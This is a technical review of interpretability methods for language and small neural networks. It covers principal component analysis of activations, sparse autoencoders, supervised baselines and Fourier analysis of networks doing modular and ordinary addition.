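Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B adds the month and the offset as ordinary numbers, rather than by rotating around the circle as small networks trained on modular addition seem to do. The model combines the two at layer 18, several layers before the answer's circle forms at that position. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from "six months after August" into a plain addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, the sum of 6 and 8. Only later layers turned 14 into February. This fits with the earlier interventions, which changed the circle at the weekday's own token, where it stores the input but doesn't carry out the addition.

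Engels and colleagues suggested that the circle of weekdays in Mistral represents time continuously, because "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues measured these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B and found that clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days lay 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. They also shifted the activation along the circle in prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and the predicted hour hardly changed. A shift of the same size along the part of the early-to-late difference that lies outside the circle changed the hour by one to two. The evidence favours seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring, rather than the continuous curve an analyst might draw through the seven points in a PCA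 plot.

### The assistant axis

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses PCA to study the characters that chat models can play. For each role, it averages the activations from a model's responses in that role to get a role vector. It then subtracts the mean role vector and runs PCA on the 377 to 463 vectors from each of three models. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components account for 70% of the variance. The first component separates the default helpful assistant from other characters. The roles' scores on this component correlate at above 0.92 across the three models, according to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), which discusses what counts as an individual in a language model.

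A few components are enough to describe the role vectors, but not the models' activations as a whole. On 18,777 responses to ordinary chat prompts, the same components account for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in the activations. The remaining variance probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses, which averaging had removed from the role vectors.

One of the models, Gemma 2 27B, has a public base version, which has not been trained to be an assistant. Running the chat model's responses through the base model gave nearly identical components. The axes may therefore come from the original training text, though the base model was reading text that an assistant had written. Steering results also support this origin, since *Where is the Mind?* reports that pushing base models along the axis made helpful characters and agreeable traits more common.

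An axis for the assistant persona computed from English prompts may not work in other languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) computes a separate axis in Qwen3-32B for each of 30 other languages and compares it with the English one by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Similarity ranges from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili, with a mean of 0.743. The axes from two independent Swahili runs have a similarity of 0.886, so noise explains little of the gap between Swahili and English. Anyone using the English axis to detect departures from the assistant character should recheck it in each language.

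### When size drowns everything else

Some activations are so large that they determine the first component by themselves. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports values up to 100,000 times larger than the others in a handful of coordinates, and only at a few tokens, typically including the first one in the prompt. These tokens often receive a lot of attention, in which case they are called attention sinks. The values hardly change with the text. Setting them to zero ruined the models' output, but setting them to their average did almost no harm.

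A few very large activations can dominate PCA. Suppose each prompt has 100 tokens, 4,096 coordinates each have a variance of 1, and one coordinate jumps to 1,000 at the first token. The jump adds a variance of $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 1000^2 = 9{,}900$, so the first component accounts for about 71% of the total variance and shows only whether a token came first. Dropping the first token solves the problem in this example. In a real model, it helps to check which coordinates and tokens dominate the variance before interpreting the components.

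Differences in vector length can have the same effect even when no single coordinate stands out. At layer 12 of Gemma 3 4B, Lee found that the first component accounted for 92.2% of the variance and that scores on it correlated with vector length at 0.99995. After Lee scaled every vector to length 1, the first component accounted for 26.1%. The scaled vectors are also closer to what the next layer receives, because each block reads a normalised copy of the stream, with most of the difference in length removed. This scaling gives consistent results when the model is rotated, unlike dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation.

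### Phantom oscillations and a model of the atomic nucleus

Sine-like components can also mislead, because PCA can produce them from data that don't oscillate. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, Shinn (2023) showed that noise, smooth change along a continuum such as time, or small misalignments between observations are each enough to cause this.

The case of misalignment is the easiest to follow. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, a work on recordings from brain cells, gives the derivation. Suppose every cell follows one shared signal $z(t)$ with its own strength $a_i$ but runs early or late by a small time $\tau_i$. Then

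$$y_i(t) = a_i z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i z(t) + a_i\tau_i z'(t).$$

When the data are shifted copies of a single signal, PCA finds a second component that follows the signal's derivative. Without the shifts there would be only one component. If the signal rises and falls once, a plot of the two components traces a loop, even though the data contain no rotation. A language model's activations for numbers or dates can produce a similar loop because they vary smoothly, with neighbouring values tending to have similar vectors.

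*From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) trained small attention-based models to predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons. One of these properties was binding energy, the energy that holds a nucleus together. In the first three principal components, the vectors for successive input numbers wound around a helix, and the third component separated even numbers from odd ones. Both patterns correspond to known physics, in which binding energy grows roughly with the size of the nucleus, and protons and neutrons tend to form pairs.

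Kitouni and colleagues give two reasons for trusting their components. First, the models recovered most of their accuracy when the researchers set all but the first few components to zero. Second, the patterns were richer than phantom oscillations, which typically have one frequency per component, with the slowest waves explaining the most variance. In the last layer before the output, the first component rose steadily with the size of the nucleus, the fifth formed a staircase like the one nuclear shell theory predicts, and the seventh alternated between even and odd.

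The first reason is weaker than the second. If predictions stay accurate with only a few components, those components hold the needed information, but a phantom wave that kept the numbers in order could hold it too. The even-odd split is much harder to attribute to smoothness, because smoothness would put neighbouring numbers close together, and here they lie apart. Two further results support the helix. It appeared only in models that predicted binding energy, whereas ordering of the numbers appeared in many others. And when Kitouni and colleagues fitted a helix and altered it, the predictions changed in a sensible way. Stretching the helix shifted them all by a constant, and widening it increased their curvature.

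Circles and waves in language models have a related explanation. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from how often pairs of words occur near each other. For months, this depends almost entirely on how far apart the months are. A matrix of that kind, where each entry depends only on distance around a cycle, always has sine and cosine waves as its principal directions. They prove that simple word embeddings then place month $i$, at position $x_i$ in the year, at

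$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{12}}\;\big(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\cos k_1x_i,\ \sqrt{\lambda_1}\sin k_1x_i,\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\cos k_2x_i,\ \dots\big),$$

where the first two coordinates form the circle and later ones add faster ripples. The prediction also matches the activations of large language models. Historical years, which don't repeat, give waves too, so waves don't show that a concept is cyclic. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries and derives a sphere for objects in the night sky.

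These waves are present in the model, and they are stable. In the embeddings Karkada and colleagues tested, the months kept their arrangement even after the removal of every sentence that mentioned two of them. But the statistics of text are enough to produce the waves, even if the model never calculates with months.

### Simple features and right angles

Even when all the variance comes from features the model uses, a feature's share of the variance can be a misleading measure of its importance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks, including transformers, to output several features of their inputs. The features had matching roles in the task, but some were harder to compute than others. The networks learned all of them equally well, yet the simpler features, and those learned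 first, took up more of the variance. PCA on such a network puts the simple features in the top components and may leave the complex ones in lower components, among the noise.

PCA plots can miss differences that a linear probe detects. In Lee's results, the plots showed no clean clusters for coherent and contradictory statements at any of the four depths, but a linear probe at layer 18 distinguished coherent statements from the others with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. The plots kept the directions with the most variance, which were not the ones that separated the classes.

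PCA can also fail to separate features whose directions aren't orthogonal, because its components must be. Suppose a model stores two independent features of equal variance along directions $u$ and $v$ that are 60 degrees apart. PCA returns $u+v$ with 75% of the variance and $u-v$ with 25%. Neither direction is a feature, and the shares differ only because of the angle between $u$ and $v$. PCA also can't return more than $d$ directions for $d$-dimensional activations, so if the superposition hypothesis is right, many features can't have their own component. PCA may still find the right plane when it gets the axes wrong, which is why it recovers circular structures better than single features.

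### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large set of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. The directions need not meet at right angles, and there can be many more of them than dimensions. For an activation $x$ of width $d$, an encoder $E$ computes $m$ feature values and a decoder $D$ turns them back into an approximation of $x$:

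$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ex), \qquad \hat x = Dz, \qquad \min_{E,D}\ \sum_x \lVert x - \hat x\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_0 .$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second counts the active features and penalises each by $\lambda$. A count is hard to minimise in training, so in practice a smoother penalty replaces it. The columns of $D$ are the learned directions. In the example with the 60-degree angle, an autoencoder could find $u$ and $v$ themselves if the two features seldom occurred together, because one active feature would then usually be enough. Lee used a ready-made autoencoder that maps the 2,560 coordinates of Gemma 3 4B's residual stream to 16,384 features. An average of 10.9 features were active per prompt.

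Sparse autoencoders take much more computation than PCA. An autoencoder of that size has about 84 million weights to train for a single layer, while PCA needs one matrix factorisation. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. The reconstruction is never exact, because keeping the number of active features low reduces accuracy. The known failures that Barez and colleagues list include features that never activate, duplicate features, one concept split over several features, and features that change when training starts from a different random seed. Sparse autoencoders also produce readable features from networks with random weights, so readability alone is poor evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned.

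Autoencoders still have some of PCA's problems. Several of Lee's candidate features followed vector length, with correlations of up to 0.91. Single directions are also a poor fit for a circle. Engels and colleagues argue that an autoencoder will cover a circle with many similar directions, each for a part of it, so they had to group directions before they could see one. In Mistral, they fitted one weekday circle in the plane they found this way at layer 8, and another to the principal components. The autoencoder's circle worked slightly less well for interventions at that layer. But when they moved both circles unchanged to layer 6, the autoencoder's circle still worked and the other had almost no effect.

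### How both compare with methods that use labels

Two benchmarks from 2025 compare PCA and sparse autoencoders with supervised methods. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested detection and steering in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In the detection task, a method has to tell text that contains a concept from text that doesn't, with a score of 1 for perfect separation and about 0.5 for guessing. In the steering task, it has to make the model bring the concept into an answer, and a second language model rates the result from 0 to 2 for the concept, the fluency and whether the answer still follows the instruction. The average scores were:

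| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |

Difference in means, one of the simplest supervised methods, subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. It beat PCA and the autoencoders at both detection and steering, even though the concepts came from descriptions of the autoencoders' own features. Much of the autoencoders' deficit in detection comes from picking the wrong feature, since choosing it with labelled examples raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, but this didn't help with steering. The linear probe detected concepts nearly as well as the best method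 but was the worst at steering. A later paper, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, disputes the ranking.

PCA may have come last in detection because of how the benchmark applied it. The benchmark took the first component of activations from text that contained the concept. If the concept is present throughout that text, it varies little, and the first component will capture something else. PCA might do better on a mixture of texts with and without the concept, but only if the concept caused more variance than anything else in the text.

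Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ask a harder question in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability. Part of it tests whether a method can find where a model holds an intermediate value in a computation, such as the digit to carry in a sum. The test applies activation patching at the supposed location and checks whether the answer changes as it should. The best results came from distributed alignment search, a supervised method that learns the subspace to copy. If $R$ is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1, the method replaces the activation $h$ with

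$$h + RR^\top(h' - h),$$

where $h'$ comes from the other run, and adjusts $R$ until the answers follow the prediction. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's raw coordinates.

Distributed alignment search trains on the same kind of intervention that the benchmark scores, so it should have some advantage. It also needs a hypothesis about what the model computes, and pairs of prompts for which that hypothesis predicts different answers. Feucht and colleagues could use it to find layer 18 because they already had the month, the offset and the sum as candidates. PCA and sparse autoencoders can be useful without such a list, as they were for the circles in GPT-2. When labels for the concept are available, the difference in means takes less compute than an autoencoder and is more accurate on AxBench.

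## Fourier analysis of weights and activations

Fourier analysis measures how strongly weights or activations repeat at regular intervals, so the analyst must first know what order the inputs come in, which principal component analysis does not require. It suits ordered inputs such as numbers, as well as any group, meaning a set with a reversible rule for combining two members into a third, as adding hours on a clock combines 10 and 3 into 1. Animal names have no such structure, so an analyst could number them alphabetically and compute a transform, but the result would depend on the numbering.

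When inputs have a natural order, Fourier analysis can use it to find structure that PCA misses. For example, if a model stores numbers on several circles of equal size, PCA cannot tell the circles apart, but Fourier analysis can if the numbers go around each circle at a different frequency.

### From token values to a spectrum

Suppose a vocabulary has one token for each number from 0 to $N-1$, and $x_n$ is the embedding of the number $n$. The discrete Fourier transform compares these vectors with a wave that completes $k$ cycles over the $N$ numbers:

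$$F_k = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\left(\cos\frac{2\pi kn}{N} - i\,\sin\frac{2\pi kn}{N}\right), \qquad P_k = \lVert F_k\rVert^2 .$$

$P_k$ is the power at frequency $k$, and the wave's period is $N/k$. Using both a cosine and a sine lets the formula detect a wave wherever it starts. Frequency 0 only measures the average, so analysts usually drop it. Frequencies $k$ and $N-k$ have equal power, which leaves 56 distinct frequencies for 113 numbers. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the power, because the power is a sum over all coordinates of the embedding.

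With ten numbers, a coordinate that is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones has all its power at period 2. A coordinate equal to $n$ never repeats, yet it has 63% of its power at the lowest frequency, and the rest falls off across the higher frequencies. Power at low frequencies is therefore weak evidence of a cycle, much like the phantom oscillations in PCA. A sharp peak at a high frequency is harder to get by accident. Shuffling the numbers and repeating the calculation gives a baseline, since shuffling spreads the power about evenly across frequencies.

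When a neuron's activation depends on two numbers, $a$ and $b$, the analyst uses a two-dimensional transform. The analyst runs the model on all $N^2$ pairs, puts the neuron's activations into an $N \times N$ table, and transforms first along the rows and then along the columns. The components are products such as $\cos(w_k a)\sin(w_k b)$, with $w_k = 2\pi k/N$. The same method applies to logits, the model's scores before the softmax, with one table for each possible answer. For the weights that connect neurons to logits, the analyst applies the transform over the possible answers.

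### Addition modulo 113

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used these transforms to work out how a small transformer computes $a+b$ modulo 113, the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network has one layer, a 128-dimensional residual stream, four heads, 512 ReLU neurons and no normalisation. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these, but it learned to answer the other pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call such delayed generalisation grokking.

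| What they transformed | Over what | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding matrix | Input numbers | Power at six frequencies, of which later parts use five |
| Neuron activations | Pairs of inputs | Mostly one frequency per neuron |
| Neuron-to-logit weights | Answers | The same five frequencies |
| Logits | Pairs of inputs | 20 large components, four for each of the five frequencies |

The five key frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each one, the embedding supplies $\cos wa$, $\sin wa$, $\cos wb$ and $\sin wb$. The attention and MLP blocks then combine them according to the identities

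$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\cos wb - \sin wa\sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\cos wb + \cos wa\sin wb.$$

This step requires multiplication. Attention can provide it, because a head multiplies its attention pattern by the values it copies, and in this network both contain waves in $a$ and $b$. The last step compares the sum with each candidate answer $c$:

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc .$$

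Here $\cos wc$ and $\sin wc$ are the same for every input, so the weights can hold them. Adding up the frequencies gives the logit

$$z_c = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos w_k(a+b-c), \qquad \alpha_k > 0 .$$

### Why the sum peaks at the right answer

Let $x = a+b-c$. The cosine for each frequency $k$ reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when $kx$ is a multiple of 113. Since 113 is prime and $k$ is smaller than 113, this happens exactly when $x$ is a multiple of 113, which means $c$ is the right answer.

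A single frequency would therefore rank the right answer first, but by only 0.0015. As $c$ runs through the 113 candidates, the remainder of $kx$ on division by 113 takes every value once. Two wrong answers therefore have remainders of 1 and 112, and both score $\cos(2\pi/113) = 0.9985$, against a maximum of 1. For frequency 14, these wrong answers are 8 away from the right one, because $14 \times 8 = 112$. Frequency 35 has a value of −0.99 at the same distance, so adding it nearly cancels their score.

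With all five key frequencies at equal strength, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answers, 16 away on either side, score about 2.59. The softmax depends on the gaps between logits. To make the right answer $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times as probable as the runner-up, a network would have to multiply a single wave by about 6,500, but would only have to multiply the sum of five waves by about 4. Training penalised large weights, which favours the solution with several frequencies.

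### Checking the formula against the network

Multiplying the MLP's output matrix by the unembedding gives a 113 × 512 matrix of weights from neurons to logits. Nanda and colleagues rebuilt this matrix from a cosine and a sine at each of five key frequencies, with an error under 0.55% of the matrix's norm, so its rank is about 10. Along each of the ten corresponding directions, a multiple of $\cos w_k(a+b)$ or $\sin w_k(a+b)$ explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the neuron activations.

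A formula using sines and cosines of one frequency, and products of two of them, explained more than 85% of the variance in activation for 433 of the 512 neurons. The 44 neurons with frequency 14 affected the logits almost entirely through sines and cosines of that frequency.

A good fit could still miss something the network's predictions depend on, so Nanda and colleagues replaced parts of the network with the formula or removed what it describes. Lower loss means better predictions, and guessing uniformly would give a loss of 4.73.

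| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the $\cos w_k(a+b)$ and $\sin w_k(a+b)$ terms in the neurons | 0.00000006 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neuron activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

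Removing the activity that the formula doesn't describe improved the predictions, so that activity was mostly noise. Four more networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, learned the same algorithm, but each used its own set of three or four key frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues also used the key frequencies to track training. They repeatedly measured how much worse the network did on its training pairs when those frequencies were removed. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, this effect grew steadily while the loss on unseen pairs hardly changed. The network was therefore building the general method long before it could use it on new pairs. The loss on unseen pairs fell afterwards, as the penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

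### Clocks and pizzas

The embeddings alone would not have revealed this algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of network on addition modulo 59 and found circular embeddings in both, but the networks computed their answers differently. A network with ordinary attention added the two angles, as Nanda's did. Zhong and colleagues call this the clock algorithm. A network whose attention pattern was constant, and which therefore couldn't use attention to multiply, averaged the two embeddings instead:

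$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The average lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which slice the point is in, hence the name pizza. This requires an absolute value, which two ReLU neurons can compute, since $|u| = \mathrm{ReLU}(u) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$. The two algorithms produce the logits

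$$z_c^{\text{clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c), \qquad z_c^{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor weakens the pizza method when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour dial, the opposite pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both average to the centre, so the average doesn't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. Using several circles helps because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. The pizza network answered 32.8% of pairs correctly with only one circle left in its embeddings and 91.4% with three. The clock network reached 100% with three.

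Telling the algorithms apart requires checking how the logits depend on $a-b$. Zhong and colleagues divided the typical spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference by its spread over all pairs. The ratio was 0.17 for the pizza network, where the difference accounts for most of the variation, and 0.85 for the clock network. They also compared the gradients of the logits with respect to the two embeddings. Averaging the two embeddings treats $a$ and $b$ alike, and the gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.99 in the pizza network, compared with 0.33 in the clock network.

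A fairly good fit can also be misleading. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle of the pizza network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits, but the clock formula explained 75%. An analyst who tried only the clock formula might have accepted it and attributed the remaining 25% to noise. Some networks used neither method, and changing a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it abruptly between the clock and pizza methods.

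### Structure that single neurons hide

Fourier transforming each neuron separately can miss structure in a network with gated neurons. In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) trained one-layer models on addition modulo 113 and measured the share of each neuron's power at its strongest frequency. The share averaged 0.34 for plain neurons and 0.17 for gated ones, although both kinds of model solved the task. The spread between training runs was large, at 0.13 and 0.12 respectively.

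The gated models' principal components were as periodic as the plain models' neurons, or more so, with 0.49 of the first component's power at one frequency. Smithline and Mascioli also combined the three weight matrices of the gated block into one array,

$$T = \sum_m d_m \otimes g_m \otimes u_m ,$$

where $d_m$ is neuron $m$'s column of $W_{\text{down}}$, $g_m$ and $u_m$ are its rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. They translated the array's main components into effects on pairs of numbers and found a concentration of 0.38. The array leaves out the gate's activation function, so it only approximates the block. A product of two waves with different frequencies contains their sum and difference frequencies instead of the originals, which may be how gating blurs the single neurons. In one run the two factors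 were each about as periodic as a plain neuron, and only their product wasn't. For a gated model, it is therefore worth running the transform on principal components as well as neurons.

### Addition in pretrained models

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found periodic structure in a model pre-trained on ordinary text, which contains little modular arithmetic. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.7% of new questions correctly. They then multiplied the output of each attention and MLP block by the unembedding, which gives the block's contribution to the score of every possible number, and applied a Fourier transform to those scores.

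The scores had unusually strong components at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Period 2.5 accompanies period 5 because a pattern that repeats every five numbers but isn't a perfect sine wave also has power at half that period. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, and the strongest waves from the attention block in layer 40 had periods of 5 and 10. Slower waves, mostly from the MLP blocks, raised the scores of numbers near 108.

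Slow waves narrow the answer to a region, and fast waves separate neighbouring numbers within it. A wave with a period of 520 raises the scores of numbers near 108, but is too flat at its peak to separate 108 from 107. A wave with a period of 10 gives 98, 108 and 118 the same score, but separates all of them from 107. Adding the five largest waves was enough to pick out 108. This pattern also fits the model's intermediate predictions, which between layers 20 and 30 were seldom exactly right but often within 10 of the answer.

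Zhou and colleagues tested this by replacing each block's output with the closest vector that contributes nothing to the scores at a chosen set of frequencies. Removing low frequencies from the attention blocks did not hurt performance, and neither did removing high frequencies from the MLP blocks, so attention blocks matter mainly for high frequencies and MLP blocks for low ones.

A model with the same architecture, trained on addition from scratch, was less accurate and used only low frequencies. Starting it with token embeddings from a pretrained model raised its test accuracy to 100%. The high-frequency waves therefore come at least partly from the embeddings, which learned them during pretraining on ordinary text.

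### Where periods 2, 5 and 10 come from

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) as another study that connects periodic features to the way language models add. Fu's group, which includes several of the researchers behind the GPT-2-XL study, examined how widespread the pattern is and how much it proves. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3. The same peaks appeared in recurrent language models, which keep a running summary of the text as they read, and in GloVe and FastText, two older sets of word embeddings. They even appeared in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others.

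To compare architectures, Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens, using a vocabulary with one token for each number from 0 to 999. They then trained a linear probe to predict a number's remainder from its embedding. The scores below rescale the probe's accuracy so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| System | Remainder modulo 2 | Remainder modulo 10 |
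|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a linear recurrent network | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | about 0 | about 0 |
| LSTM with residual connections added | 85 | 39 |
| Frequency of each number in the text | about 0 | about 0 |

All the systems in the table had the peaks, and the plain LSTM had more power at period 10 and its harmonics than the transformer did.

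Changes to the training text showed even more clearly that the peaks can appear without good probe results. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with a random draw from the overall distribution of numbers, the transformer still had the peaks, but the probe fell to chance. The frequencies of the numbers are enough to produce the peaks, but the remainders become separable only when the text also contains information about which numbers occur in which contexts. Moving real sequences of numbers into unrelated texts lowered the modulo 10 score from 85 to 29. Keeping the original texts but allowing at most one number in each attention window lowered it to 45.

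Models trained only on addition acquired their periods differently. With numbers of up to nine digits, the tokeniser splits each number into blocks of three digits, so each output block is a sum modulo 1000. These models developed peaks in their Fourier spectra, and remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 were almost perfectly separable. With numbers of up to three digits, every number is one token and the task involves no modular arithmetic. The spectra then varied with the optimiser and random seed, and probes for the remainders stayed near chance. In base 15, the remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 were separable instead, so the periods depend on the notation.

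### Why a peak does not guarantee separable classes

Fu and colleagues describe their theorem as a result about sparsity in the spectrum, but it concerns the power at one period and its harmonics, however much power there is elsewhere. Let $T$ divide $N$, and sort the numbers into $T$ classes by their remainder. Let $\mu_r$ be the mean embedding of class $r$, and $\mu$ the mean of all the embeddings. A wave with period $T/\ell$, where $\ell$ is a whole number from 1 to $T-1$, has the same value at $n$ and $n+T$. The sum in the transform can therefore add up each class first:

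$$F_{\ell N/T} = \frac{\sqrt N}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1} \mu_r\, e^{-2\pi i \ell r/T}.$$

The transform at these frequencies depends only on the class means. A Fourier transform also preserves total squared length, so adding up the power over all values of $\ell$ gives

$$\Phi_T = \sum_{\ell=1}^{T-1}\lVert F_{\ell N/T}\rVert^2 = \frac{N}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1} \lVert \mu_r - \mu\rVert^2 .$$

If $\Phi_T$ is zero, all the class means coincide, and the logistic regression probe used in these experiments learns nothing. With equal class means, the gradient of its loss is zero when all its weights are zero, and because the loss is convex, that point is the optimum. The probe therefore needs nonzero power at the period to learn the classes.

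The theorem is stated for every linear probe, which is too strong. Suppose the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 have the values −1, 0, 1 and 0. The even and odd numbers have the same mean value, so there is no power at period 2. Yet a linear probe that labels values above 0.5 as even and the rest as odd gets three of the four right.

Power at the period isn't sufficient either. The proof uses embeddings with a single coordinate, $A\,(n \bmod T) + B\lfloor n/T\rfloor$, and the simplest case is $A=1$ and $B=T$, which makes the coordinate equal to $n$. A linear classifier with $T$ classes can only cut this line into at most $T$ intervals and assign each to one class. But the remainders run through 0 to $T-1$ over and over along the line. Every complete cycle inside an interval contains exactly one number from the chosen class, and incomplete cycles at the cuts can add at most $T-1$ correct answers. The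 accuracy is therefore at most

$$\frac1T + \frac{T-1}{N},$$

or 10.9% for remainders modulo 10 among 1,000 numbers. The class means still differ, and $\Phi_{10}$ comes to 8,250. Multiplying all the values by a constant makes it as large as one likes without helping the classifier.

In this example the power forms a smooth slope, with no misleading peak at period 10. A noisy coordinate can have a visible peak and the same problem. Suppose the coordinate is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10. For 1,000 numbers, the pattern contributes a power of 1,000 at period 2, while the noise contributes about 100 at every frequency. The peak is obvious, yet a threshold at zero classifies only about 54% of the numbers correctly, because the transform combines evidence from all 1,000 numbers while the classifier uses only one at a time.

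Fu and colleagues looked for the direction that best separates the classes relative to the spread within each class. The LSTM's best ratio of separation to spread was about a hundredth of the transformer's, because the spread within its classes swamped the periodic signal.

Fu and colleagues criticise Nanda's and Zhou's groups for inferring modular structure from spectra. This is a fair warning about embedding spectra, but both groups also removed frequencies and measured the effect on the model's answers, and the theorem doesn't weaken that evidence. A successful probe also doesn't show that a model uses the remainders. The best evidence in *Convergent Evolution* that a model uses them is that the ordinary transformer, when fine-tuned on sums of six- and nine-digit numbers, learned much faster than the one trained on randomised numbers.

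### Other groups

Waves suit modular addition because they turn it into multiplication: $e^{iw(a+b)} = e^{iwa}e^{iwb}$. Other groups have functions with the same property, which a Fourier transform can use in place of waves. When the order of combination matters, as it does for shuffles of three objects, single numbers aren't enough, and the transform needs matrices $\rho$ that satisfy $\rho(gh) = \rho(g)\rho(h)$, called representations.

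There are six shuffles of three objects. They have two representations by single numbers and one by $2\times2$ matrices, with six entries in total, which is just enough to express any function on the group. The counterpart of $\cos w(a+b-c)$ is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of

$$\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}.$$

If $c$ is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, so its trace in the $2\times2$ representation is 2. For every wrong answer, the trace is 0 or −1. The trace of a rotation by an angle $\theta$ is $2\cos\theta$, which gives the formula for modular addition again. An analyst can therefore apply the same procedure to a network trained on shuffles, but has to know the group in advance to choose the matrices.

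### On-off variables

A set of $n$ switches, each either −1 or 1, also forms a group, with multiplication switch by switch as its rule. Its "waves" are parity functions, the products of the values of some subset $S$ of the switches. Every function of the switches is a sum of them:

$$f(x) = \sum_S \hat f(S)\prod_{i\in S}x_i, \qquad \hat f(S) = 2^{-n}\sum_x f(x)\prod_{i\in S}x_i .$$

If the output is 1 when two neurons agree and −1 when they differ, then $f = x_1x_2$. The coefficient is 1 for the pair and 0 for each neuron alone. Correlating each neuron separately with the output would miss this joint effect, but the pair's coefficient shows it.

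Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, apply Fourier analysis to a layer's neurons by recording only whether each is on or off. A hundred neurons have about $10^{30}$ subsets, too many to check one by one. The existing Goldreich–Levin search algorithm uses samples to estimate the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients for a family of subsets, and discards the family if the sum is too small.

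Most on-off patterns never occur in real activations, so Reing and colleagues set the function to zero for those patterns. Two neurons that always switch together are interchangeable in the data, so complicated subsets that add nothing can get large coefficients. To address this, the method leaves out any neuron that is redundant given those already in the subset. In a test with four relevant variables and 96 random ones, 1,000 samples per estimate were enough to recover the variables' importance fairly closely, but with 50 samples only the largest coefficients appeared reliably. Recording only on and off also discards the size of each activation, which would lose most of the information in a smoothly varying wave such as Nanda's.

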